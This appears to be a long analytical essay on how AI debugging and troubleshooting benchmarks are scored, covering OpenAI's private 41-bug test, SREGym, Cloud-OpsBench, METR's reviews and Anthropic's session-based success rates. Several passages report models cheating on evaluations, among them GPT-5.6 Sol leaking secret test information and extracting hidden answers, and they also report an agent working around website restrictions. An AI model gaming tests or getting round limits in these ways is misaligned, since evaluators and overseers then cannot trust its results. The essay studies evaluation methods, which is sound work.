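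GPT-5.5 scored about 50% on this test and no more than 5.8% on OPQA, and OpenAI published both results in the same card. Both tests use real problems that held up OpenAI's staff. The OPQA problems may have been harder, since each took a whole team more than a day, and the grading may have been stricter. Some of the OPQA problems were also impossible. Quoting only one of these scores would give a very misleading impression of how well GPT-5.5 could debug research code.

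OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra's 78.05% is below the company's "indicative threshold for High capability". The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High overall in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that this is the first model it has released to the public at that level.

This rating does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the debugging threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High self-improvement from "additional informational assessments", and the overall rating does not indicate the score on any one of them.

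### How precise is 78.05%?

A score of 78.05% is 32 successes out of 41 tasks. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the 41 include the six auditing tasks. If those six were extra and counted toward the score, there would be 47 tasks, and neither 36 successes (76.6%) nor 37 (78.7%) would give the published score. So the auditing tasks are probably either among the 41 or left out of the score.

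GPT-5.5's 50.5% is harder to explain, because 20 successes out of 41 would be 48.8% and 21 would be 51.2%. The median of several such runs could be 50.0%, halfway between those, but not 50.5%, so OpenAI must have used partial credit or some kind of average. The two scores may not be the same statistic, which makes the apparent gain of about 28 points less certain.

If Astra did solve 32 of 41 bugs, the next question is how much of that was luck in the choice of bugs. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates, and it works better for small sets than simply adding and subtracting two standard errors. For a success rate *p* on *n* bugs, the 95% interval uses *z* = 1.96:

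(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 32/41 and *n* = 41, this is (0.827 ± 0.135)/1.094, or about 63% to 88%. A model that could solve two-thirds of such bugs might have scored 78% on this set, and so might one that could solve 85%. Narrowing the range to about five points either side of the score would take around 260 bugs. Even a company of OpenAI's size might struggle to find that many bugs that took researchers hours or days to solve and have well-documented solutions.

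This interval treats the 41 bugs as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose them, so readers can't correct the interval for any bias in the choice. If OpenAI picked bugs that were easy to package into a workspace, Astra might do worse on the rest.

The interval also means we can't conclude with the usual 95% confidence that Astra's true success rate is below the threshold, unless the threshold is close to 90%. The threshold must be above 78.05%. Each bug is worth 2.4 points, so if OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, one more solved bug would have taken Astra past it.

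Comparing two models is easier, because they attempt the same bugs. Suppose GPT-5.5 solved 21 and Astra solved 32. If Astra solved everything GPT-5.5 did plus 11 more, equally good models would produce a result this one-sided about 0.1% of the time. If Astra gained 15 bugs but lost four, the figure would be about 2%. Either result would be good evidence of a real improvement, provided OpenAI scored both models in the same way. OpenAI could show how strong the evidence is by publishing the pattern of successes and failures, which would not reveal anything about the bugs themselves.

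### More attempts and more thinking

A model's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its pass@k for that bug is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A bug that the model solves one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%.

This could make a large difference to a score like Astra's. A model might always solve 20 of the 41 bugs, solve another 12 half the time and never solve the remaining nine. With one attempt at each bug, it would solve 26 on average, or 63%. With four attempts and credit for any success, its expected score would be 76%. With many attempts, its score would approach 32 out of 41, which is the 78.05% that OpenAI reported. Nothing indicates that OpenAI counted successes this way, but its text doesn't rule it out.

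Security tests in the same system cards show how wide the gap can be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, measured GPT-5.5's pass@1 at 66.7% and its pass@5 at 90.5% on expert-level hacking tasks. If the model had a two-in-three chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 99.6%, so there were presumably a few tasks it almost never solved. Irregular, a security company, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

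OpenAI scores repeated attempts differently depending on the purpose of the test. When it simulated network attacks with GPT-5.5, it counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass such a scenario more than half the time. For a test on flaws in web applications, OpenAI ran three attempts and reported pass@1 to measure consistency.

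Both choices are sensible for hacking, where an attacker may need only one success and will know when it happens. In debugging, the value of extra attempts depends on whether anyone can recognize the right answer. If a crash is easy to reproduce, an engineer can try five proposed fixes and keep the one that works. But if a week-long training run produces a slightly worse model, five conflicting explanations may leave the engineer little better off. Pass@1 is therefore the fairer measure for most open-ended troubleshooting.

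The other way to give a model more chances is to let it think for longer. OpenAI calls the amount of thinking "reasoning effort", and since July 2026 it has plotted many scores as curves across different levels of effort. These curves are more useful than a single number because which of two models scores higher can depend on how much they are allowed to write. On a test of finding flaws in web browsers' code, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well when they produced similar amounts of text. But GPT-5.6 Sol could write for longer, so its highest score was 79.1%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-6 Sol. Something similar may explain why GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor on the 41 bugs.

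In another of its tests, where agents train small language models, OpenAI found that higher effort sometimes hurt results because the agents optimized too narrowly for the evaluation.

Reporting the best point on a curve also biases the result slightly upward. For the imaginary model above, luck on the 12 uncertain bugs would move a single run's result up or down by about 1.7 bugs. If OpenAI ran it at five levels of effort and effort made no difference, the best of the five results would be about two bugs, or five percentage points, above the true average. OpenAI does not say in its text whether Astra's 78.05% is the best point on its curve.

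### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Several missing details would change how to read the result:

| Missing from the cards' text | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How OpenAI grades an answer | A partial explanation might count as a success |
| The number of attempts and how OpenAI combines them | The same model could score 63% or 78% |
| The reasoning effort behind the 78.05% | Astra may have had more thinking time than GPT-5.5 |
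| The threshold for High | Astra could be one bug short of it or eight |
| The agent's tools, time limit and starting information | A hint about where to look could remove most of the search |
| Whether a person could solve all 41 bugs under the same conditions | If four were impossible, Astra solved 86% of the others |
| A separate score for the auditing tasks | Astra could have failed all six and still scored 78% if they are among the 41 |

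The most important omission is the grading method. OpenAI says the test measures whether models can "find and resolve" bugs, but it interprets the results as evidence that they can identify "likely causes" of failures, which is considerably easier than fixing them.

One clue to the method is a chart in OpenAI's April card that shows GPT-5.5's results by roughly how long each bug would have taken a researcher. For that chart, OpenAI counted any help that would unblock the user as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. OpenAI had to convert the results to pass or fail, which suggests that its ordinary scores allow partial credit. If Astra's 32 successes were counted the same way as those in the chart, some may be useful hints rather than complete solutions.

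For a biology test on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, OpenAI gives a threshold of 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs who took the test. It has published no such threshold for the debugging test. In an appendix to the September card, OpenAI states only that Astra is below the *Critical* threshold, the level above High. This is consistent with the main text but much less informative.

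OpenAI replaced OPQA because some of its problems were impossible, so it should have said that someone had checked that all 41 bugs in the new test were solvable. It may well have checked them. If the grading is sound, the 78% score shows that most of the bugs are solvable, which nobody could show for OPQA's problems.

### Is a private test worth having?

The main advantage of a private set is a lower risk of contamination. ExploitBench, a security test in which models try to exploit published flaws in a browser component, shows how much this can matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7%. OpenAI then built a version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, and their scores fell to 31.5% and 5.5%. The original version gives partial credit and combines five attempts, so memory doesn't account for the whole drop. But OpenAI did catch Astra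 using a different published flaw that it remembered after it failed to exploit the one it had been given.

The 41 bugs are also a realistic sample of work that mattered. They arose naturally rather than being injected for a test, and the researchers who lost days to them had no reason to make them easy to grade. Because the set stays the same, it also helps check whether a rising success rate comes from better models or easier tasks.

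Even if a test is private, however, a model may have seen the answers. The fixes are presumably in OpenAI's code and internal discussions. OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps these out of its training data, or whether an agent could find a later fix by searching the files in its workspace. In Monorepo-Bench, another internal test, OpenAI starts the agent from a version of the code that predates the change. It could easily describe any similar precaution here.

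Private tests can also contain mistakes that only the developer can find. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many of the candidates were correct. Some early versions of a model inferred that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and, to its credit, reported it. An outsider could not have found it from the scores alone.

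A high debugging score is good advertising for OpenAI, but it also brings a model closer to a rating that requires more safeguards. These opposing incentives make it hard to guess the direction of any bias, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to examine the test.

Shared benchmarks avoid some of these problems. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that about 60 researchers contributed for the data company Scale AI. In each task, an agent tries to improve some part of AI development, such as the choice of training data. The score is how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, the score is 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 13 models with an average of 29.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%.

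These scores are weak evidence about debugging, and a perfect result may be impossible on many of the tasks, so comparing 29.7% with 78.05% makes no sense. But RSI Bench ranks models from competing companies by a single rule that none of those companies wrote. OpenAI's cards compare only its own models on the 41 bugs, so nobody knows how Claude would do on them.

OpenAI could fix much of this without publishing the bugs. It could release its grading instructions, the number of attempts, the threshold and a table of which anonymous bugs each model solved. The UK AI Security Institute and Irregular already test OpenAI's models before release, and one of them could check under a confidentiality agreement that every bug is solvable and the grading is fair.

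## Deciding whether the fault was found and fixed

An attempt that identifies the cause of a bug but doesn't fix it can pass under one grading rule and fail under another. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule, and OpenAI hasn't published its rule for the 41 bugs.

### Six standards of success

The table lists six standards a tester could apply, roughly from loosest to strictest. The last column applies them to the crash that hit tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, based on Anthropic's own account.

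| Standard | How to check it | The training-job crash |
|---|---|---|
| The symptom stops | Watch the system after the repair | Probably met, since Claude "confirmed a fix" |
| The agent names the right cause | Compare its answer with a known cause, if there is one | Probably met, but nobody had a known answer to compare it with |
| The failure happens on demand | Switch the suspected cause on, several times | Met: Claude reproduced the crash reliably |
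| Removing the cause ends the failure | Remove that one thing and change nothing else | Probably met, though Anthropic doesn't describe the fix |
| Nothing else breaks | Test the rest of the system and keep watching | Not reported |
| The agent broke no rules | Compare its actions with its permissions | Not reported |

The last two rows matter because Claude's work could have caused problems for other people. Someone presumably switched on the debugging flag for a reason, and removing it everywhere could leave a team without checks or logs that it needs. Claude was also working on live jobs, so a colleague could have lost hours of training if Claude restarted their job to test a setting. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either happened, but it doesn't rule them out.

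An attempt can meet one of these standards without meeting the ones below it, because an agent can name the right cause and still fail to repair the fault. Clark and colleagues found that agents in SREGym that diagnosed a failure correctly went on to repair it only 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and on whether there were unrelated disturbances. A strict tester would therefore require an attempt to meet the chosen standard and every standard below it.

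### How a restart hides a fault

Suppose a memory leak slowly uses up a service's memory and crashes it after six hours. Restarting the service frees the memory and clears the alert. A tester who checks half an hour later will record a success, but the service will crash again. This is a false pass, a failed attempt that the scoring rule counts as a success. A restart loop passed some of the original ITBench's repair problems in the same way.

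In SREGym, the type of command that restarts an application accounted for 29% to 40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made.

A restart can still be the right thing to do. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, tells them that in a major outage they should get the system working as well as they can before looking for the root cause. They can send traffic elsewhere, for example, and should save logs and other evidence for later. An agent that restarts the leaking service has done something useful, but it hasn't found the fault, and a tester should not score it as if it had.

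Clark and colleagues found that agents still repaired the failure in 22% to 62% of the cases they misdiagnosed. Without disturbances, Claude Code repaired 54% of the failures it misdiagnosed and 84% of those it diagnosed correctly. About a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

Some of these repairs were lucky, because the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. Others weren't, because the agent submits its diagnosis before it finishes the repair and may learn the real cause when its first attempt fails. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Revising a diagnosis in this way is good troubleshooting, so it would be fairer to ask the agent for a second diagnosis after the repair.

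A tester can make the loosest standard much stricter by requiring the recovery to last. *SRE-Marathon* credits a repair only if the agent acted on an affected service and the system's health check then returned to normal and stayed there. If the fault never triggered that check, the benchmark requires proof that someone corrected the faulty code or setting.

Agents almost never repaired the fault. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and an agent could score up to 66.7 without repairing anything, because two-thirds of the credit was for grouping the alerts correctly and locating the fault. The low repair rate reflects the time limit as well as the agents' ability. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and the agent could act only once every two minutes, so it had two to six chances.

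### Naming, reproducing and removing a cause

"The right cause" can mean several things. *PRAXIS* (2025) presents an agent that traces cloud failures through both services and their code. It scores the agent separately on naming the faulty service and on explaining how the fault produced the symptoms. SREGym's judge model grades an answer on where the fault is, what exactly is wrong and how far the damage extends, and an answer that completely misses any of these fails.

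In one of SREGym's self-sustaining overloads, Codex found the resource limit that contributed to the failure but dismissed the application's settings, the other half of the cause, as a side effect. This answer might have passed a test that required only naming a faulty component.

Removing the suspected cause of a failure shows whether it was responsible, but reproducing the failure shows only that the cause can produce it. For example, triggering the old library bug on demand didn't prove that it had caused all of OpenAI's crashes, some of which came from the faulty processor.

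Google gives two reasons why engineers often have to settle for a probable cause. A failure may occur only when several factors combine, or only when the system is already in a particular state. The company may also be unable to accept another outage just to confirm the cause. A separate copy of the system helps with both problems, but it costs money and may not behave like the original.

A test can also disturb the system it measures. Google's example is detailed logging, which can make a slow system slower and leave engineers unsure whether the problem is getting worse by itself. The flag in Anthropic's incident was also a debugging setting. An engineer who switches on extra diagnostics to study one crash could cause another, so a careful test ends by putting everything back as it was.

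Checking that nothing else has broken is open-ended in a different way, because there is always more to check. Google's *Testing for Reliability* points out that passing tests don't necessarily prove a system is reliable, though failing tests generally prove it isn't. A tester can at least look for obvious damage. For example, *SRE-Marathon* records the share of an agent's actions that reached beyond the services a fault could have affected or violated an explicit safety rule.

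### Scoring the investigation

All of these standards apply to the outcome. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Lyu and colleagues also score how the agent reached that outcome. Its 754 cases cover 57 types of fault, such as wrong database passwords, overloaded processors and coding mistakes. The faults occur in two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique (11 services) and TrainTicket (41 services).

To build it, Lyu and colleagues used a language model to help write 800 plans for breaking these applications. They ran each plan on a real cluster and rejected 46 that didn't produce a stable, diagnosable symptom. Snapshots of the remaining cases hold about 600 saved answers each for OnlineBoutique and 1,700 for TrainTicket, and an agent can choose which answers to look at and in what order.

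The agent receives a description of the symptom, 12 diagnostic tools and a list of allowed labels for components and fault types. It must pick one component and one fault type. *Joint accuracy* is the share of cases in which both are right.

Each case also has a graph of the evidence that a sound diagnosis needs. In one OnlineBoutique case, the currency service gets no traffic because of a labeling mistake. The system sends requests only to copies of the program with two particular labels, and the running copies have only one of them. A complete investigation has to establish:

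- **A:** no copies are available to receive traffic
- **B:** which labels the system is looking for
- **C:** which labels the running copies have
- **D:** a configuration file that shows both sets of labels, which can replace B and C

The rule for this case is A and (D or (B and C)). An agent that finds only A and B gets 0.75 for partial coverage, but its evidence is incomplete. The graph allows for different routes and tools, so an agent doesn't have to copy an expert's exact commands. Two experienced engineers reviewed every graph, and a third settled disagreements. This review led to changes in 9.4% of the graphs.

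Lyu and colleagues tested 11 models. The average joint accuracy was 0.59 on OnlineBoutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket. The best scores were 0.78, from the Chinese model GLM-5.1, and 0.68, from GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models would probably do better, but its results show most clearly how the answer and the evidence can come apart:

| GPT-5's investigations | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket |
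|---|---|---|
| Right cause, complete evidence | About 35% | About 39% |
| Right cause, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% |
| Wrong cause, complete evidence | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong cause, incomplete evidence | About 28% | About 30% |

GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of cases on both systems. If a success also required complete evidence, its success rate would fall to 35% on one and 39% on the other.

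The averages also don't show that, on TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard cases were slowdowns that the testers created with a chaos-engineering tool. The services still looked healthy, and there was no explicit clue to the cause. Clark and colleagues' objection to such tools applies to *Cloud-OpsBench* too. I expect a good engineer would also struggle with some of these cases, so the zero is weak evidence about how GPT-5 would handle a real slowdown.

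### Does missing evidence matter if the answer is right?

Lyu and colleagues checked whether the graphs were too strict by reading 100 investigations, from GPT-5 and two other models, that reached the right answer with incomplete evidence. Only 5% had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had left out of the graph. In 73%, the agent saw a telling error message and stopped without tracing it to its source. In the other 22%, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent guessed.

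Stopping early is often sensible. Experienced engineers recognize familiar errors, and they don't collect proof of everything they already believe. In one case, the shipping service was set to find copies labeled "shipping_service". The agent saw that the service had found none and correctly reported a mismatch, but never looked up the real label, "shippingservice". In practice, an engineer could correct the label and see whether traffic returned, which would be quicker and more convincing than a full investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* doesn't allow repairs, so its agents can't check a diagnosis this way.

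But sometimes the missing fact is needed for the repair. In another case, an application was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw the connection fail and blamed the port, but it never checked which port the database was using (3306). In a third, the agent blamed a slow product catalog on a delay in the code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. Both diagnoses were right, but an engineer would have had more work to do before fixing either fault.

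Complete evidence is also a good sign that the answer is right. When GPT-5 completed the evidence, it named the right cause about 90% of the time on OnlineBoutique and 96% on TrainTicket. When it didn't, the figures were 54% and 49%. Easy cases probably explain part of the difference, since they make both the evidence and the answer easier to find. Still, it seems worth checking whether the agent has supported each step, and an engineer can do this without knowing the cause.

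Complete evidence isn't enough on its own, though. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected complete evidence and still gave the wrong answer in 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases.

The harness strongly affects how thoroughly an agent investigates. Lyu and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several harnesses with a limit of 50 tool calls, up from 20 in the main comparison. On TrainTicket, the model gathered complete evidence in 38% of cases and answered 55% correctly when run in a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In Codex, it gathered complete evidence in 81% of cases and answered 67% correctly. Accuracy rose much less than evidence completion, so much of the extra work presumably confirmed answers that the model would have given anyway. On OnlineBoutique, Codex raised joint accuracy to 0.86, higher than any model in the main comparison.

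I think missing evidence matters most when someone has to act on a diagnosis they can't easily test. If a fix takes a minute to try and another to undo, the result of trying it is better evidence than any graph. If the fix requires restarting a month-long training run, an engineer should want to see the whole chain of evidence first.

### Automatic tests and expert review

Most coding benchmarks use tests to determine whether a change succeeded. Expert code reviewers look for more than passing tests. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has compared the two approaches.

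In August 2025, METR published a small study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored its work with tests it couldn't see, which the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

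METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time it took to do a typical task from scratch.

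Zero mergeable changes out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of all test-passing changes were ready to merge, none of four would be ready about 6% of the time. METR's own staff also did the reviewing, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

A larger study, published by METR in March 2026, fixed several of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for bad tasks. Four maintainers of three of its projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers didn't know whether an AI or a person had written each change.

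The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes, so expert review is far from perfect. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even then, the models scored about 24 points lower under expert review than under the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

Some changes were rejected only for being untidy, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the problem. Untidiness matters little when the fix is switching off a flag during an outage. The more serious problems could affect any repair, so the tests' false passes are a concern for troubleshooting too. But the 24-point gap is specific to this kind of coding and shouldn't be subtracted from a debugging score.

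Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It uses Claude's success rate as evidence only that the code works.

Neither of METR's studies shows that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after review. The newest model in the later study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. METR found some evidence that scores under expert review were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

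Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests included with a real code change often check for that specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found this problem in only one of 27 tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, at least, passing bad work seems to have been a much bigger problem than failing good work.

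I would use automatic checks to decide whether the system has recovered, and have an expert review a random sample of the successes. The review would catch repairs that work for the wrong reason, without anyone having to read every log.

### Shortcuts and cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In METR's August study, the agent sometimes found the human developer's finished solution on GitHub. METR excluded these runs, which was easy because there were only a few.

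By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make one of METR's results almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

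METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
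| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

How the tester counts cheating also affects an ordinary success rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

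Each choice has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding the attempts could leave an easier set of tasks, because a model may cheat more on tasks it finds hard. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting cheating as success measures something few people want to know, because an engineer with a broken system has no hidden answer for the agent to copy.

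Counting these attempts as failures is the best default for a troubleshooting test. The tester should also publish the number of cheating attempts, so readers can work out the other two rates. A tester can only count the cheating it detects, though. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, which would make rates from different tests harder to compare.

Outside a test, an agent can similarly get the right result by doing something it wasn't allowed to do. *SRE-Marathon* halves a run's score if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets. The penalty is the same for one violation as for 20, so the final score is a poor guide to how often an agent breaks the rules. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its systems would need a separate count of violations.

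This problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases make it more important to know what limits the engineer set when Claude was given the crashing training jobs, and whether Claude kept to them.

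## Scoring real work sessions

Anthropic's 76% comes from problems that its staff were working on anyway with Claude Code. Most of these problems had no known answer when the work began, so the Claude model that judged the sessions had nothing to compare the agent's answer with.

### From a session to a percentage

The unit of scoring is the session, one stretch of work between a person and the agent. Its record contains the person's requests, the agent's commands and their results, and both sides' replies.

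Each session falls into one of four tiers: trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended. A language model assigned the tiers, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A Claude judge then counts a session as successful if the agent "clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections", in Anthropic's words. A correction is when a person steps in to fix, redirect or take over the work.

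The table applies this rule to five imaginary versions of the training-job crash.

| What happens in the session | Does the fix work? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude finds the debugging flag by itself | Yes | Success |
| Claude blames a lack of memory, the engineer points out that the machines have plenty, and Claude then finds the flag | Yes | Failure |
| Claude blames the wrong setting, and the engineer reports that the jobs are still crashing | No | Failure |
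| Claude blames the wrong setting, the crashes happen to pause, and the engineer thanks it | No | Success |
| Claude lists four possible causes and the engineer closes the session | Unknown | Unclear |

The rule is strict about hints. In the second version, the engineer got a working fix, probably much faster than by working alone, but the session counts as a failure because of one useful hint. The word "clearly" should also make the judge count doubtful sessions as failures. The fourth version is a false pass, which the rule can't prevent unless the judge notices something the engineer missed.

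### The four curves

Anthropic published the results as a line chart and gave only the last open-ended value in the text. The other values below are approximate readings of the chart from *RSI Is the New AGI*.

| Tier | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | About 65% | About 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

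The open-ended rate rose 50 points in six months, so it was about 26% in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a sharp jump since early 2026, which suggests that most of the increase came after the new year. The chart begins with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ends with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

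The gap between the easiest and hardest tiers shrank from about 60 points to about 14. An agent that succeeds on 76% of open-ended problems still fails one trivial task in ten, which is a little odd. Some of those failures probably have little to do with ability. The user may have changed their mind halfway through, or the record may end before the outcome is clear. If such sessions are equally common in every tier, the highest rate an agent can reach under this rule is not far above 90%, so 76% is closer to the maximum than it looks.

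The 76% is also out of date, because Anthropic has released several stronger models since May. It has used other measures in its later statements about their research ability. In its August risk report, Anthropic described internal research as significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it judged that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The same month, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This figure is unrelated to the 26% success rate from the previous November.

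METR's outside review of Anthropic is weak support for a success rate on problems without clear answers. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it saw internal performance data. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

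### Details that could move the rate

Anthropic's essay doesn't give the number of sessions behind the 76%. Even with only 25 open-ended sessions in each month, the rise from 26% to 76% would be about four standard errors, far too large to be luck. The number of sessions matters more for how precise the 76% is. With 100 sessions, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, and with 1,000 it would be under three. The real margins would be wider, because sessions from the same engineer on the same incident aren't independent.

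The rules for sorting sessions into tiers are also missing. If the classifier reads a whole session, how the work went may affect the tier it assigns. Suppose an engineer asks why a service is slow and Claude finds the cause in three minutes. The classifier may label the task routine, though the same request would have looked open-ended if Claude had struggled with it for two hours. This would take successes out of the top tier and make the 76% too low. A classifier that labeled every vague request open-ended could make the figure too high by filling the tier with easy problems. Sorting sessions by the opening request alone would avoid the first problem but not the second.

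The judge's instructions would show what counts as a correction. "Now check the other cluster" is a new request, while "No, I meant the other cluster" is a correction, and many real messages fall in between. Claude Code also asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands (WinBuzzer, *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code*, 2026). An engineer who refuses permission may be stopping a mistake or just being careful on a live system.

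Abandoned sessions could make a larger difference. If 65 of 100 open-ended sessions succeed, 20 fail and 15 end with the engineer giving up without comment, the success rate depends on how the judge scores those 15. It is 65% if the judge counts them as failures, 76% if it leaves them out, and 80% if it passes them because it finds no correction. The word "clearly" suggests that Anthropic would not pass them, but the essay doesn't explain how the judge treats them.

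### What a missing correction means

The most serious difficulty is that engineers often can't tell whether the agent is right about an open-ended problem. If nobody corrects Claude, its work may have been right, or it may have contained errors nobody could see.

The same rule therefore measures success fairly well in the bottom tier, where users can easily check the result, but much less well in the top tier, even though one chart shows both tiers.

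The size of the error depends on how many failed sessions go undetected. Let *d* be the share of failed sessions that either the engineer or the judge catches, and assume neither ever rejects good work. The recorded failure rate is then *d* times the true failure rate. In May the recorded failure rate was 24%, so the true success rate was 1 − 0.24/*d*.

| Share of failures caught | True success rate behind a recorded 76% |
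|---|---|
| 100% | 76% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 30% | 20% |

The November result limits how many failures the engineers and the judge could have missed in May. About 74% of open-ended sessions counted as failures in November, so even if every session had really failed, they must have caught at least 74% of the failures. If they still caught at least that share in May, the true success rate was at least 68%, and higher if they sometimes rejected good work. It could be much lower only if failures became harder to catch over those six months, or if the engineers and the judge became worse at catching them.

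Both may have happened, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot. Suppose that 80 of 100 sessions failed in November, and that six of those failures were too subtle for anyone to notice. If the next models avoided 50 of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones, the recorded success rate would rise from 26% to 76%, while the true rate would rise from 20% to 70%. The improvement would be real, but the share of failures that nobody catches would grow from under 8% to 20%.

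People also have less time to check agents' work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. After the release of Claude Fable 5, the Claude Code team said in a remark quoted by Data Science Dojo that they used to check that Claude had done the work right, and now they check "that it's doing the right work". Both accounts are later than the May figure, but the change probably began before that summer. An engineer who no longer checks the details will make fewer corrections, whether or not the details have improved.

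This also affects Anthropic's broader claim that its staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less for a year. The decline is some evidence that Claude's code works, but growing trust in Claude would produce the same trend. To separate the two, Anthropic would need to measure how carefully staff were checking the code, for instance by counting how often they opened the files Claude had changed.

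### The case for counting real sessions

Despite these problems, real sessions have several advantages over a benchmark. Nobody had to simplify the tasks so that an agent could attempt them in a sealed workspace. The model can't have memorized the solution to a crash that began this morning. Real sessions also keep supplying new tasks, which matters because models' scores on fixed tests can quickly approach the maximum. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

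The people judging the work also need it to succeed. A good explanation won't satisfy an engineer with tens of thousands of crashing jobs for long if the jobs keep crashing. The engineer will come back and complain, and the judge will see a correction. The main exception is a fault that returns later. If the engineer opens a new session the following week, the first session may already count as a success. Anthropic could fix this by linking sessions about the same problem and waiting a month before scoring them.

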